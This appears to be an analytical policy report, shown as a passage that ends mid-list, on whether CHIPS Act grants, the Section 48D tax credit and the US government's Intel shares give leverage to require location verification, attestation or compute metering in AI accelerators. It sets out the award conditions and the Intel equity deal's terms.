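# CHIPS Act awards and government equity stakes as leverage over governance features in AI chips

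## What are chip governance features, and who decides whether a chip has them?

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the United States pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the country. Since August 2025 the government has also taken shares in chip companies, beginning with Intel. Over the same years, some researchers and legislators began to ask the chip industry for AI chips that would let an outsider, such as an official, check whether a chip is in a forbidden country or how much computing it has done. A government that pays for factories, or owns part of the companies that run them, could ask for such chips in return. Whether it would get them depends a good deal on who decides what goes into a chip, and the company that owns the factory seldom decides this for AI chips.

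The chips are accelerators, data-centre chips made for training and running AI models. A governance feature is a function that lets an outside party check or limit where or how the owner uses such a chip. It is built into the chip itself, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or its package (the housing that joins it to memory and to the circuit board). Policy papers usually call these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Some ordinary products have similar functions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and Google, which remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It also cites a less encouraging precedent, the National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which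 had a back door for government officials.

Proposed chip governance features vary widely in readiness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty of them into four categories: currently deployable; near-term, which need engineering but no fundamental research; requires R&D, which are plausible but have no working prototype; and speculative. Ansari based the ratings on published literature, not original tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Three features cover most of what governments have asked for.

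### Location, attestation and metering

In location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through glass fibre, where light is slower. A dishonest owner can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot remove delay. A few such servers could show that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location.

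IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the subject, compared several methods and found delay-based verification, which uses timed pings, the most promising. Ansari cites an estimate that this would require several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years, and considers the software version feasible in the near term. A highly tamper-resistant hardware version still requires R&D. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed pings more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommended backing them with a few inspections.

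Nvidia already offers something close to this. Customers of its Fleet Intelligence service install a small program on each server, which reports to Nvidia's machines. According to The Standard's December 2025 report, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the service can locate chips about as well as other internet-based services. Nvidia presented the software as opt-in at that time, but on 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are specialist firms that rent out AI computing power. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reported that the requirement would cover more than 100,000 processors. The program itself is data-centre software. The governance feature is the key and signing function in the chip, which the program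 needs to prove which chip it is reporting on.

Whether this technology is ready has become a political question because of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a means of knowing where exported chips are. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private that of course they could comply. Both statements appear in Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the matter, he concedes that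 Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence than either side's word, but only for customers who install the program willingly or under contract, which presumably excludes smugglers.

A check in firmware would be harder to leave out, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia could add one with just a firmware update, since the chips already have the communication hardware. But Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and a decoy in a permitted country could then answer in the chip's place. They propose identifying chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead, and report up to 100 per cent accuracy in re-identifying them, though so far only in small-scale tests.

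Attestation is a cryptographically signed report from a chip about its identity, software or state. On Nvidia's accelerators, it starts with a key permanently burned into the chip's fuses during manufacture. When the chip starts, its boot circuitry checks the firmware's signature. Later, software on the server collects measurements of the chip's configuration, signed with certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and sends them to a verification service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates whenever it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Attestation therefore depends on circuitry, firmware and a data-centre service, and Nvidia controls both the service and the reference values. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations; the older Hopper chips get monitoring but not attestation.

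Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term where it builds on these commercial functions. A version that could withstand a hostile state with physical possession of the chip requires R&D. So does attestation of the workload itself, for instance proof that a training run stayed under a legal limit, because verifying that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware does not show what its owner computes on it.

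Metering, which counts the operations a chip performs, would do that last job. CNAS describes a strict form in which the chip slows down or turns off once it has done all the work its licence allows. Engineers have proposed several ways to build a meter. One design spreads about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors everything that passes in and out of the accelerator, so much of the feature would be in the package. The cheapest option adapts the performance counters that the H100 already has. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give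 access to them.

Ansari classifies on-chip metering as requiring R&D. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's accelerators to have it. By that estimate, if development began in January 2027, metering would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

### From architecture to sale

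Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes a "fabless" strategy, in which outside suppliers handle wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging while Nvidia concentrates on design, quality assurance, marketing and customer support. About 31,000 of its 42,000 employees work in research and development.

An Nvidia AI chip starts as an architecture, a plan that specifies how many computing cores the chip will have, how much memory bandwidth, and which security blocks. Nvidia decides this, taking into account what its largest customers will buy. A meter built into the circuitry has to be part of this plan, since it needs room on the silicon and connections to the parts whose work it counts. Circuit design then turns the plan into logic and the logic into a geometric layout. Nvidia's engineers can write a new security block themselves or adapt an open design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.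 The foundry, which makes the chip for Nvidia, supplies the rules a layout must follow to be manufacturable but doesn't decide what the circuits do. A government or customer that wants a feature added at this stage has to get Nvidia to include it.

Tape-out, the handover of the finished layout to the foundry, fixes which circuits the chip will have. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Blackwell, checks the layout against its rules and prepares the masks, the stencils from which it prints each layer. Adding a missing circuit after that requires a revised layout and new masks, or has to wait for the next product. During wafer manufacture, TSMC decides which factory does the work, on what schedule and with what process settings. It could look for a feature in the layout, within limits, if told what to look for. In principle a foundry can also alter a layout, but Ansari counts a back door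 inserted at the foundry among the most serious attacks open to a hostile state. A foundry that added a governance feature without its customer's consent would be doing technically the same thing, and few designers would probably send it their next chip.

Packaging mounts the processor next to its memory on a common base. Nvidia uses CoWoS, a TSMC technology, and buys the memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. The enclosure with a guarantee processor would be added at this stage. A packaging company could install it and confirm that it is in place, but Nvidia would have to design the accelerator's connections around it. Contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products, and they can check that a feature responds as Nvidia specified.

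If a chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia, Nvidia can add functions through firmware updates after the chip is made, even after it is sold, and can remove them the same way. The foundry, the chip's owner and the government cannot do this because none of them has the signing key.

A few more parties have a say when the chips are sold. Server makers and cloud companies buy the accelerators, and data centre operators choose what monitoring software runs beside them, unless Nvidia requires a particular program as a condition of doing business, as it now does with foreign neoclouds. Operators and auditors can use attestation to check a chip, but they rely on Nvidia's reference values to do so. A government can refuse an export licence or attach terms to it, but it cannot put anything into the chip itself.

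The AI chip supply chain is concentrated, but companies at each stage have a different kind of power over the chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives this concentration as one of four reasons why governments can govern AI through chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) names TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design, and ASML and others for manufacturing equipment. TSMC could stop the production of a Blackwell accelerator, but only Nvidia can change what the accelerator does. CNAS named Nvidia, Intel and AMD, all of which design chips, as best placed to develop governance features.

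### The public instruments and three tests of leverage

The US government funds this chain mainly at the factory stage. A CHIPS grant is a payment from the Commerce Department towards a chip plant, made under a contract called a direct funding agreement. The investment tax credit, Section 48D of the tax code, gives a company back part of what it spends on building and equipping a chip factory in the United States. Since August 2025, the government has also acquired shares in chip companies, starting with Intel, which runs factories and designs chips, including accelerators.

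Leverage is the power to obtain something from a particular party because that party values what one can give or withhold. TSMC may value a subsidy for an American factory very highly, but Nvidia, which receives none of that money, may welcome the factory and still see no reason to change its chip designs. A subsidy gives the government leverage over the recipient until it is paid, and after that only to the extent that the government can claim the money back.

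One test of any grant, credit or shareholding is whether it binds the company that designs the chip. If it binds only a foundry, someone must still show how the foundry's obligation would also bind the designer.

A CHIPS Act award or government equity stake may not give the government influence over product design, even when the company designs AI chips. The award contract may cover only buildings, machinery and foreign investment, and a shareholder may have no say over what the engineers design. Intel is the case to watch because it designs AI accelerators and the government owns part of it, though what the government can demand depends on the rights attached to its shares.

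A meter built into a chip's circuitry would require the government to keep pressure on the designer through years of development and several more of deployment, which is longer than a presidential term. A location check in firmware could arrive much sooner, but the company that signs the firmware could remove it with a single update, so the obligation to keep it would have to last as long as the chips remain in service.

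## What conditions come with CHIPS grants and tax credits?

A company that takes a CHIPS grant accepts some obligations for ten years, which is about as long as a governance feature would need. The obligations mostly concern where the company builds, whom it does research with and how it recruits workers. The Commerce Department's authority to add one about the chips themselves depends on a few lines of the statute.

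### From application to payment

Congress created the grant programme in January 2021 and put $39 billion into it in August 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. NIST first published the main funding notice, *CHIPS Incentives Program*, in February 2023. Under the notice, a company began with a short statement of interest and could then submit a draft application for written comments. The full application had to include a financial model for the fab's whole useful life, normally at least 20 years, and name the customers, or kinds of customer, that would buy the fab's output.

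If Commerce thought an award likely, it offered the applicant a nonbinding preliminary memorandum of terms. It then hired outside lawyers and consultants, at the applicant's expense, to review the company's finances, security and environmental plans. After this review, the two sides negotiated the final terms and put them into a direct funding agreement.

Commerce set the size of each grant individually. NIST expected most awards to cover between 5 and 15 per cent of a project's capital cost, and each applicant had to show that the money would lead to investment that would not otherwise happen. Officials looked at the project's expected return and pressed applicants to raise as much private money as they could. A grant calculated this way includes little more than the project needs, so if Commerce also wanted an expensive change to the company's products, it would probably have to pay extra.

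According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), Commerce signed its first preliminary memorandum in December 2023 and announced its first final award nine months later, in September 2024. By the end of January 2025, it had promised 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, and two of them also received loans worth $5.5 billion. As of June 2026, another 12 companies had preliminary memoranda but no final award.

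Recipients spend their own money first, and Commerce reimburses them as their projects reach agreed milestones, some for construction and some for training or running costs. The expected completion dates run from November 2024 to October 2033, so Commerce will still owe some companies money into the 2030s. By law, Commerce sets dates for each project to start and finish, and if the company misses them, Commerce must recover the grant progressively, up to the full amount. Commerce can waive this if the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause of the delay.

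### The guardrails

Congress's most detailed conditions restrict what a recipient may do in or with the countries of concern, currently China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In September 2023, Commerce turned them into a regulation, NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), usually called the guardrails rule.

One guardrail bars a recipient, for ten years from the date of the award, from entering into a "significant transaction" that materially expands its capacity to manufacture chips in a country of concern. The statute, *Semiconductor incentives* in the U.S. Code, has exceptions for "legacy" chips, broadly those of the 28-nanometre generation or older. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the working limits. An existing plant may grow by 5 per cent over the ten years, or by 10 per cent if it makes legacy chips. Any new chip plant counts as an expansion and is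 allowed only if it makes legacy chips and the host country's market uses at least 85 per cent of its output by value.

A company that plans such a transaction must tell Commerce, which has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. If the company goes ahead anyway, it has to repay the whole grant, unless Commerce accepts measures that reduce the security risk. NIST expected few companies to reach that point. It also thought that a chipmaker that lost its grant would still finish its American fab, because it would already have spent so much on it.

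The other guardrail limits research. A recipient may not knowingly do joint research or enter into technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on any technology that Commerce has told the recipient raises national security concerns. Such entities include companies organised under Chinese law and firms on the main US trade blacklist, the Entity List. The restriction lasts for the term of the award. If a recipient violates it, Commerce must recover the full award and has no discretion to reduce the amount. A separate provision, *Prohibition relating to foreign entities of concern* in the U.S. Code, bars grant money from going to such entities, and NIST reads it as stopping recipients from using the money to buy goods or services from them.

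Commerce's first draft, in March 2023, applied to any "affiliate" of the recipient, using a threshold of 50 per cent of the voting interest. Congress had set the threshold at about 80 per cent, and only for the factory limit. Commerce deleted the term "affiliate" after several companies pointed this out. The factory limit now binds the recipient and the other companies in its 80 per cent group, while the research limit in the statute binds only the recipient.

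That meant a parent company could avoid the research limit by having one subsidiary take the grant and another do the forbidden research. Commerce therefore announced that it would add further terms to individual agreements as needed. Under these terms, if a company that controls the recipient, or is under the same control, does research that the recipient may not do, Commerce can demand remedial measures or recover some or all of the grant. The final rule covers fewer companies automatically, but a negotiated agreement can cover more of them and set more flexible penalties.

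Commerce also left other matters to negotiation. The draft rule had treated transactions as significant once they totaled $100,000 over the term of the agreement, a tiny sum when a fab costs billions. The final rule leaves the threshold to each agreement. Each agreement also records the capacity of the company's existing plants in countries of concern and any research partnerships the company may continue, and the two sides can agree to amend it.

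The Semiconductor Industry Association argued in its *Comments to CPO on Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) that the draft went beyond the statute, because Congress had expressly exempted existing legacy plants. The association had a point, since the exemption has no cap on growth. Commerce kept its 10 per cent cap anyway, reasoning that a company could otherwise avoid the limit by enlarging an old plant instead of building a new one. Commerce was willing to read its powers broadly when it thought a condition would otherwise fail.

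In response to the 85 per cent test, chipmakers told Commerce that they sell to manufacturers and distributors and often cannot tell where a chip ends up. They asked to count the place of first shipment instead. NIST refused, acknowledging that companies might need new ways to track their products into final goods but saying it believed they could develop them. The test concerns older chips from plants in countries of concern, and a company can comply using sales records, without changing the chip. It still bears on location verification because Commerce made some recipients responsible for knowing where their chips go.

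### Shareholders, profits and workers

Congress limited grants to building and equipping the fab, preparing the site, developing the workforce and reasonable running costs, so a recipient cannot spend the grant on share buybacks or dividends. But a company that receives $1 billion towards a fab frees $1 billion of its own cash for buybacks. Commerce tried to address this by asking applicants about their buyback plans for the next five years and giving credit for promises of restraint. Those promises bind a company through its contract, which also determines the penalty for breaking them, because Congress attached no special clawback.

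Large recipients also have to share unexpected profits. Under NIST's *Catalyzing Private Investment*, a company with more than $150 million in direct funding gives the government part of any cash flow that exceeds the company's projections by more than an agreed margin. If a company forecasts $10 billion over the life of a project and the margin is 20 per cent, the government takes a share only of cash flow above $12 billion. The terms differ from project to project, and NIST expected them to matter only where a fab did far better than forecast. Commerce created the requirement, using its authority from Congress to make payments to the department a condition of support. A company that refused to pay would be in breach of contract.

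Both Congress and Commerce set workforce terms. The statute requires applicants to commit to training and to programmes that expand employment for economically disadvantaged people, and to secure commitments from colleges or other training bodies. Commerce also required applicants seeking more than $150 million to provide a childcare plan covering both construction workers and the fab's staff. It "strongly encouraged" project labour agreements, which set pay and conditions with construction unions in advance. Companies without one had to submit other plans to keep the work on schedule.

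An applicant must make the statutory commitments to be eligible for a grant. Penalties after the award are weaker. None of the statute's clawbacks covers a broken workforce promise, although Commerce can withhold payments that depend on workforce milestones. Congress also told the department's inspector general to check whether recipients had kept these promises on time.

Critics complained that Commerce had added unrelated social aims to a factory programme. The best-known version of this complaint came from the columnist Ezra Klein, who in 2023 compared this style of policy to an everything bagel. He argued that each aim might be reasonable alone, but that together they made it harder to build anything. Some evidence supports the general charge. The Congressional Research Service quotes a funding applicant who said in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated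 than expected", and several companies blamed delays on uncertainty over federal funding.

Commerce replied that nobody can build or run a fab without workers, and that childcare brings in workers who would otherwise stay out of the workforce. Events in Arizona support at least part of this argument. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first fab there from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. Its plan to bring in workers from Taiwan set off a dispute with the local building unions, which ended in an agreement that reportedly included support for a training programme. Congress also wrote these aims into the statute, so it is hard to blame Commerce for them. The Congressional Research Service attributes the delays it describes to slow funding, missing skills, environmental planning and weak demand, and does not trace any of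 them specifically to childcare or hiring plans.

A governance feature would be harder to defend this way than childcare, which can help get a fab built and staffed. A location check in an accelerator would help with neither, so an official would have to justify it on security grounds alone.

### Does any condition reach the chip itself?

Several provisions come close to covering governance features in chips. An applicant must tell Commerce what type of chip technology it will produce, and Commerce must consider whether that technology serves the country's economic and national security interests. The applicant must also have a plan for supply chain risks, including risks to "integrity". A company that makes or packages chips must have procedures against cloning, counterfeiting and relabelling. The funding notice also favours applicants that protect their supply chains against tampering.

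These duties cover what the company makes and how it guards production. None of them requires a chip to report its location, attest to its software or count its operations. A fab can satisfy them with inspections, records and locked doors. They protect chip buyers from fake or sabotaged chips, whereas a governance feature lets an outside party check on the buyer.

Other sections of the same chapter of the U.S. Code address the security of chips as products. One has the Defense Department encourage groups of companies to develop "measurably secure" microelectronics for the military, the intelligence agencies and critical infrastructure. It allows the department to use CHIPS grants for this, and fabless designers may take part. The chapter, *Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors for America*, also has a section on funding for the development and adoption of measurably secure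 chips. Congress therefore provided funding for security features for particular buyers and purposes, but did not make those features a condition of every grant.

The guardrails regulate how a foundry and its customers share design information, because Commerce worried about what a Chinese customer might learn. A recipient may give a customer technical information only for designing chips that the recipient will make for that customer. But a customer is not a "related entity" merely because it buys from the recipient. Neither Nvidia nor TSMC controls the other, so the guardrails on TSMC's grant do not bind Nvidia.

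### Could Commerce add one?

The best argument that Commerce could make governance features a condition of an award is based on 15 U.S.C. 4659, which allows the Secretary of Commerce to enter into contracts, grants and other agreements "on such terms as the Secretary considers appropriate". The wording is broad, and Commerce has already relied on it. When companies objected that Congress had not extended the research limit to a recipient's related entities, NIST cited this clause as its authority to add the terms by contract.

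Other parts of the statute help the case for requiring location checks in AI chips. Commerce may approve a project only if it finds that the project is in the economic and national security interests of the United States. It may also consider whether the applicant has been responsive to security needs set by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. An official could argue that a fab built to produce powerful accelerators serves the national interest only if those accelerators do not end up in a Chinese military laboratory, and that a location check is therefore an appropriate term. Grants are voluntary, so a company that dislikes the term can turn the money down.

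However, section 4659 lets the Secretary choose terms only in carrying out Commerce's responsibilities "under this chapter", and the grant programme's stated purpose is to bring about investment in American facilities and equipment. Congress also set out the conditions in detail, down to the number of days a company has to answer a notice. It would be odd for Congress to write such detailed rules about legacy chips but leave the power to require design changes in AI chips to a general clause.

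The wording on loans adds to the doubt. The section of the U.S. Code that governs both grants and loans provides that a loan or guarantee "may include any other terms and conditions" the Secretary finds appropriate, and it has no matching sentence for grants. A court might infer that Congress wanted to keep the terms of grants closer to the listed conditions. But section 4659 mentions grants by name, so this objection seems to me the weakest.

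Each term that Commerce has already added has a basis in the statute. Childcare relates to the commitments to workers, profit sharing to the power to require payments, and the related-entity terms to a research limit that companies could otherwise evade. Among governance features, attestation has the strongest basis, because a chip that can prove its identity is hard to clone or relabel, and Congress requires applicants to combat both. Location verification would need a broader reading of the statute, one that applies the aim of keeping CHIPS money from benefiting countries of concern to the chips a funded fab makes. Metering has almost no basis, since no condition in the statute concerns how much computing a customer does.

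On balance Commerce could probably defend an attestation term that a recipient had agreed to for its own chips. A general rule that imposed metering on every recipient would be much easier to attack. (Whether the same clause lets Commerce take shares is a separate dispute.)

Commerce could also fund a feature directly. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a research programme in which Commerce expects to use "other transaction agreements". These are not subject to the standard terms for federal grants and procurement contracts, which leaves more room for negotiation. If a company applied for money to develop a tamper-resistant meter, the meter would be the purpose of the award, which would avoid most of the legal difficulty. However, developing the meter with public money would not in itself commit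 the company to putting it in its products.

Timing is a more practical obstacle than the law. Commerce could have asked for a feature while companies were still competing for awards, but 19 of them now have signed agreements, and it can change those only if the company sees a benefit in agreeing. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that a grant worth "4% or less" of a project's total value seemed more appropriate than the existing percentages. TSMC and Micron have both brought their grants below that level by promising more of the investment they were already making, which is much easier than changing a product. Micron also received another $275 million as part of its revision. Intel gave the government shares, and its revised deal released it from its project milestones. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly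 cancelled or reduced.

The 12 companies without final awards were in a weaker position because Commerce had made them no binding commitments. But fiscal 2026 was the last year of CHIPS Act funding for the incentives programme, so unless Congress provides more money, the department has few new grants to bargain with.

### The investment tax credit

The Section 48D tax credit, which the Internal Revenue Service administers, supports many of the same fabs as the grants. In comments to the tax authorities, SIA (2023) described the two programmes as separate but complementary. The credit covers capital investment in a facility whose primary purpose is to manufacture chips or chipmaking equipment. A design office does not qualify, so a fabless designer cannot claim the credit unless it builds a factory.

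In 2022, Congress set the tax credit at 25 per cent of qualifying investment. In 2025, it raised the rate to 35 per cent for property that enters service after the end of that year. The Congressional Research Service says a project must begin construction before 31 December 2026 to qualify. That deadline still stood in July 2026, when the agency listed further support for fabs among Congress's options. A fab that meets the deadline can keep earning the credit as equipment arrives in later years.

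Under the credit's own guardrail, a company must repay the credit through its taxes ("recapture") if it materially expands chip manufacturing in a country of concern within ten years, with exceptions for legacy chips. The ten years start when the property that earned the credit enters service, while a grant's ten years start on the award date. A company that takes both can therefore face restrictions for more than ten years. One commenter asked Commerce to align the two periods, but NIST declined because Congress had fixed the period for grants.

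Officials can ask a grant applicant for a better offer, attach conditions or refuse the grant. They have no such discretion over the tax credit, which a company is entitled to if its fab qualifies, even if it has refused a request from the Commerce Department. Tax officials check whether the investment qualifies and whether the company has broken the recapture rule. They don't negotiate a memorandum of terms or make a finding about the national interest.

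Samsung's project in Texas shows how much of the support comes from the tax credit, which is not negotiated. The Congressional Research Service puts the expected investment in Austin and Taylor at $37 billion and the grant at about $4.7 billion, or 12.8 per cent of the investment. The size of the credit depends on how much of the investment qualifies, and some costs, such as land, will not. The table uses three assumed qualifying shares. It applies a single rate to the whole project, although property that entered service before 2026 would earn 25 per cent and later property 35 per cent.

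| Share of the $37 billion that qualifies | Grant | Credit at 25% | Credit at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.7 billion | $4.6 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 80% | $4.7 billion | $7.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 100% | $4.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $13.0 billion |

At the current rate, the credit is worth more than the grant if at least 37 per cent of the investment qualifies. If 80 per cent qualifies, the credit is worth more than twice as much as the grant, and the 2025 increase alone would add about $3 billion, nearly two-thirds of the grant's value. Officials would not have negotiated anything in return for that increase.

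If Commerce had made the grant depend on a location check in Samsung's chips, Samsung could have refused, giving up $4.7 billion but keeping a credit of perhaps $10 billion. It would have compared the $4.7 billion with the cost of designing the feature and the sales it might lose to rivals whose chips lacked it. If Commerce had added the condition after paying three-quarters of the grant, Samsung would have risked only the remaining $1.2 billion, unless the contract allowed Commerce to recover what it had already paid. At the 4 per cent that Lutnick preferred, the whole grant would come to about $1.5 billion. A smaller grant saves taxpayers money but gives a company less reason to accept conditions.

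Only Congress can change the credit's conditions. It could extend the deadline and, in the same bill, require a company to repay the credit if its fab produces accelerators without a specified feature. This rule would put far more money at stake than any grant condition and would apply to every claimant without negotiation. It would still apply to the company that owns the fab, and a foundry could comply only by refusing to make designs that lacked the feature.

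## What did the government gain and give up when Intel's grants became shares?

In Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement*, signed in November 2024, Commerce promised the company up to $7.865 billion in CHIPS grants. By August 2025 it had paid about $2.2 billion and still owed $5.7 billion. Commerce then paid the rest early and dropped most of its conditions in exchange for Intel shares. Intel also designs accelerators, so it could build a governance feature into one itself.

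### Shares for money already promised

The contract for the exchange, dated 22 August 2025, is an exhibit to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice a US company files after a major event. Most of the money for the shares came from the unpaid part of the grants, and the rest came from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act programme that pays Intel to make secure chips for the US government. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, the programme is meant to improve the military's capabilities and secure a domestic chip supply.

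| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid CHIPS grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, in escrow | $20.00 |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

Intel (2025) announced this as a 9.9 per cent stake. That is a percentage of the 4,377 million shares that existed before the deal. Once Intel had issued all the new shares, the same holding would be 9.0 per cent. A target of 9.9 per cent probably explains the odd price of $20.74, because at $20 the unpaid grants would have bought another 10 million shares and taken the total past 10 per cent.

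Intel's shares closed at $24.80 after the announcement, as Channel News' *Trump Locks In 10% Intel Stake* reported, so Commerce was getting them about 17 per cent below the market price. It was also paying with money it had already agreed to give Intel for no shares, provided Intel met its milestones. Financially, this was plainly a good deal for the government.

Commerce received the 274.6 million shares on 27 August 2025, the day it paid the $5.695 billion. Intel holds the other 158.7 million in escrow, in its own name but for Commerce's benefit, and releases one share for every $20 it receives in Secure Enclave payments. Commerce cannot vote or sell those shares until Intel releases them. If any remain after the last date for payments, Intel must give Commerce half of them at no charge and cancel the other half, regardless of why the money was not paid.

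Commerce has been slow to pay Intel the Secure Enclave money. Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter to 27 June 2026 reports that the company released 13 million escrowed shares in the first half of the year and still held 143 million. Commerce had therefore paid only about a tenth of the money, and it owned about 290 million shares outright. That was 5.8 per cent of Intel's 5,044 million shares, well short of the 9.9 per cent in the headlines. Intel (2026) announced in October that it had sold $23 billion of new shares to the public, which reduced Commerce's percentage slightly. At $100 a share, for example, it would have fallen to about 5.5 per cent.

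The stake's value has changed much more than its size. On 30 October 2026 Intel's shares fell by 29 per cent to $65.76, and The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) valued the government's holding at $28.5 billion after the fall. That figure includes the shares in escrow. Commerce had paid roughly $6 billion for the 290 million shares it already owned in June, which would have been worth about $19 billion at $65.76 each if it had sold none of them.

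Other shareholders bore the cost. Intel must release the escrowed shares at $20 each whatever they are worth, so it records a loss when the share price rises. In the second quarter of 2026, this loss was $12.5 billion, which turned what would have been a pre-tax profit of about $1.7 billion into a loss of $10.8 billion.

The escrow rule also made a threat by Commerce to withhold Secure Enclave money stronger when Intel was weak than it is today. If Commerce makes a $20 payment, it gets a whole share. If it never makes the payment, it keeps the $20 and eventually gets half a share. At the August 2025 share price of $24.80, paying would have left Commerce $4.80 better off and not paying $12.40 better off, so it stood to gain financially by withholding the money. The two choices are equal at $40. At $65.76, paying is worth about $46 a share to Commerce and not paying about $33. Commerce's gain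 is a loss to Intel's other shareholders, so they would now lose less if the payments stopped than if they continued, leaving aside whatever Intel earns or spends on the work itself.

### The warrant and the limits on selling

Commerce also received a warrant to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's direct and indirect ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 per cent, and the warrant expires in August 2030. An internal reorganisation, such as moving the foundry into a subsidiary, does not count. The warrant carries no votes until Commerce exercises it, and Intel can then choose to pay its value in cash instead of issuing shares.

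The warrant in effect penalizes selling the foundry, and the penalty grows with Intel's share price. Exercising it would have been worth about $1.2 billion to Commerce at $24.80 a share and would be worth $11 billion at $65.76. A buyer would have to factor in that cost, which gives Intel a strong reason to keep control of its factories until 2030. Intel reported in its June accounts that it did not expect the warrant to become exercisable.

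For the first year, Commerce could not sell any of its holding. Since late August 2026 it has been free to sell the shares it has received, but only in government auctions or broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many buyers, so it cannot sell the whole block privately to one company. Intel does not have to help with an underwritten sale of fewer than about 101 million shares, or with more than two underwritten sales in twelve months, and it can postpone a sale for up to 45 days if its board thinks the timing would do serious harm. Intel registered the shares for possible resale on 5 September 2025, as the contract required. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date states that the registration was not itself a sale.

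These limits matter because an unhappy shareholder's usual power is to sell. Commerce could threaten to sell if Intel refused a request, and a sale of several billion dollars of shares might well push the price down. But Commerce would then get less for its own shares. Intel would also know about the sale in advance, and selling would end whatever influence the shares gave.

### How Commerce has to vote

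Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, so Commerce gets the same published accounts as anyone else.

The government also cannot vote its shares as it chooses. Commerce must attend every shareholders' meeting, in person or by proxy, so that its shares count towards the quorum. It must vote for every candidate and proposal the board recommends and against every one it does not. It cannot consent to shareholder action without a meeting unless the board advises it to. Intel warned investors that these terms would reduce other shareholders' influence, since the board can now count on the government's shares in each contested vote.

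There are three exceptions. Commerce may vote as it likes on proposals that would have Intel break the share agreement or the warrant, that would end or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the federal government, or that would seriously impair Intel's ability to carry out the deal. Separately, Commerce never has to cast an unlawful vote.

All three exceptions let Commerce protect what the government already has, but none lets it start something new. If an investor group tried to cancel the deal, for example, Commerce could vote against the attempt, though the board would probably oppose the group as well.

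### What happened to the grant conditions

Intel and Commerce changed the original grant contract on 27 August 2025 through Intel's *Implementing Amendment to Direct Funding Agreement* (2025). The amendment deletes the schedule of milestones that Intel had to reach before each payment. Instead, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion, the full value of the award, on eligible project costs. This certification did not prove that any particular fab was finished.

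The government gave up its right to share in the cash flow when an Intel project does better than expected. It also gave up the clauses on reporting, the workforce programme and construction wages, and nearly all of Intel's general promises about what it would and would not do. Intel must still meet any wage or workforce duty that Congress imposed.

Intel also gained freedom to move money between projects. It may now spend all of the $1.5 billion Commerce awarded for the Ohio project on its other sites, as long as no single project receives more than $3 billion. Commerce had originally tied payments to factories it wanted in particular places, but now it mostly has to trust Intel's judgement about where to build.

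The conditions that survived are close to the minimum that Congress requires:

- Intel may not expand chip manufacturing in China and the other countries of concern beyond the guardrails' limits.
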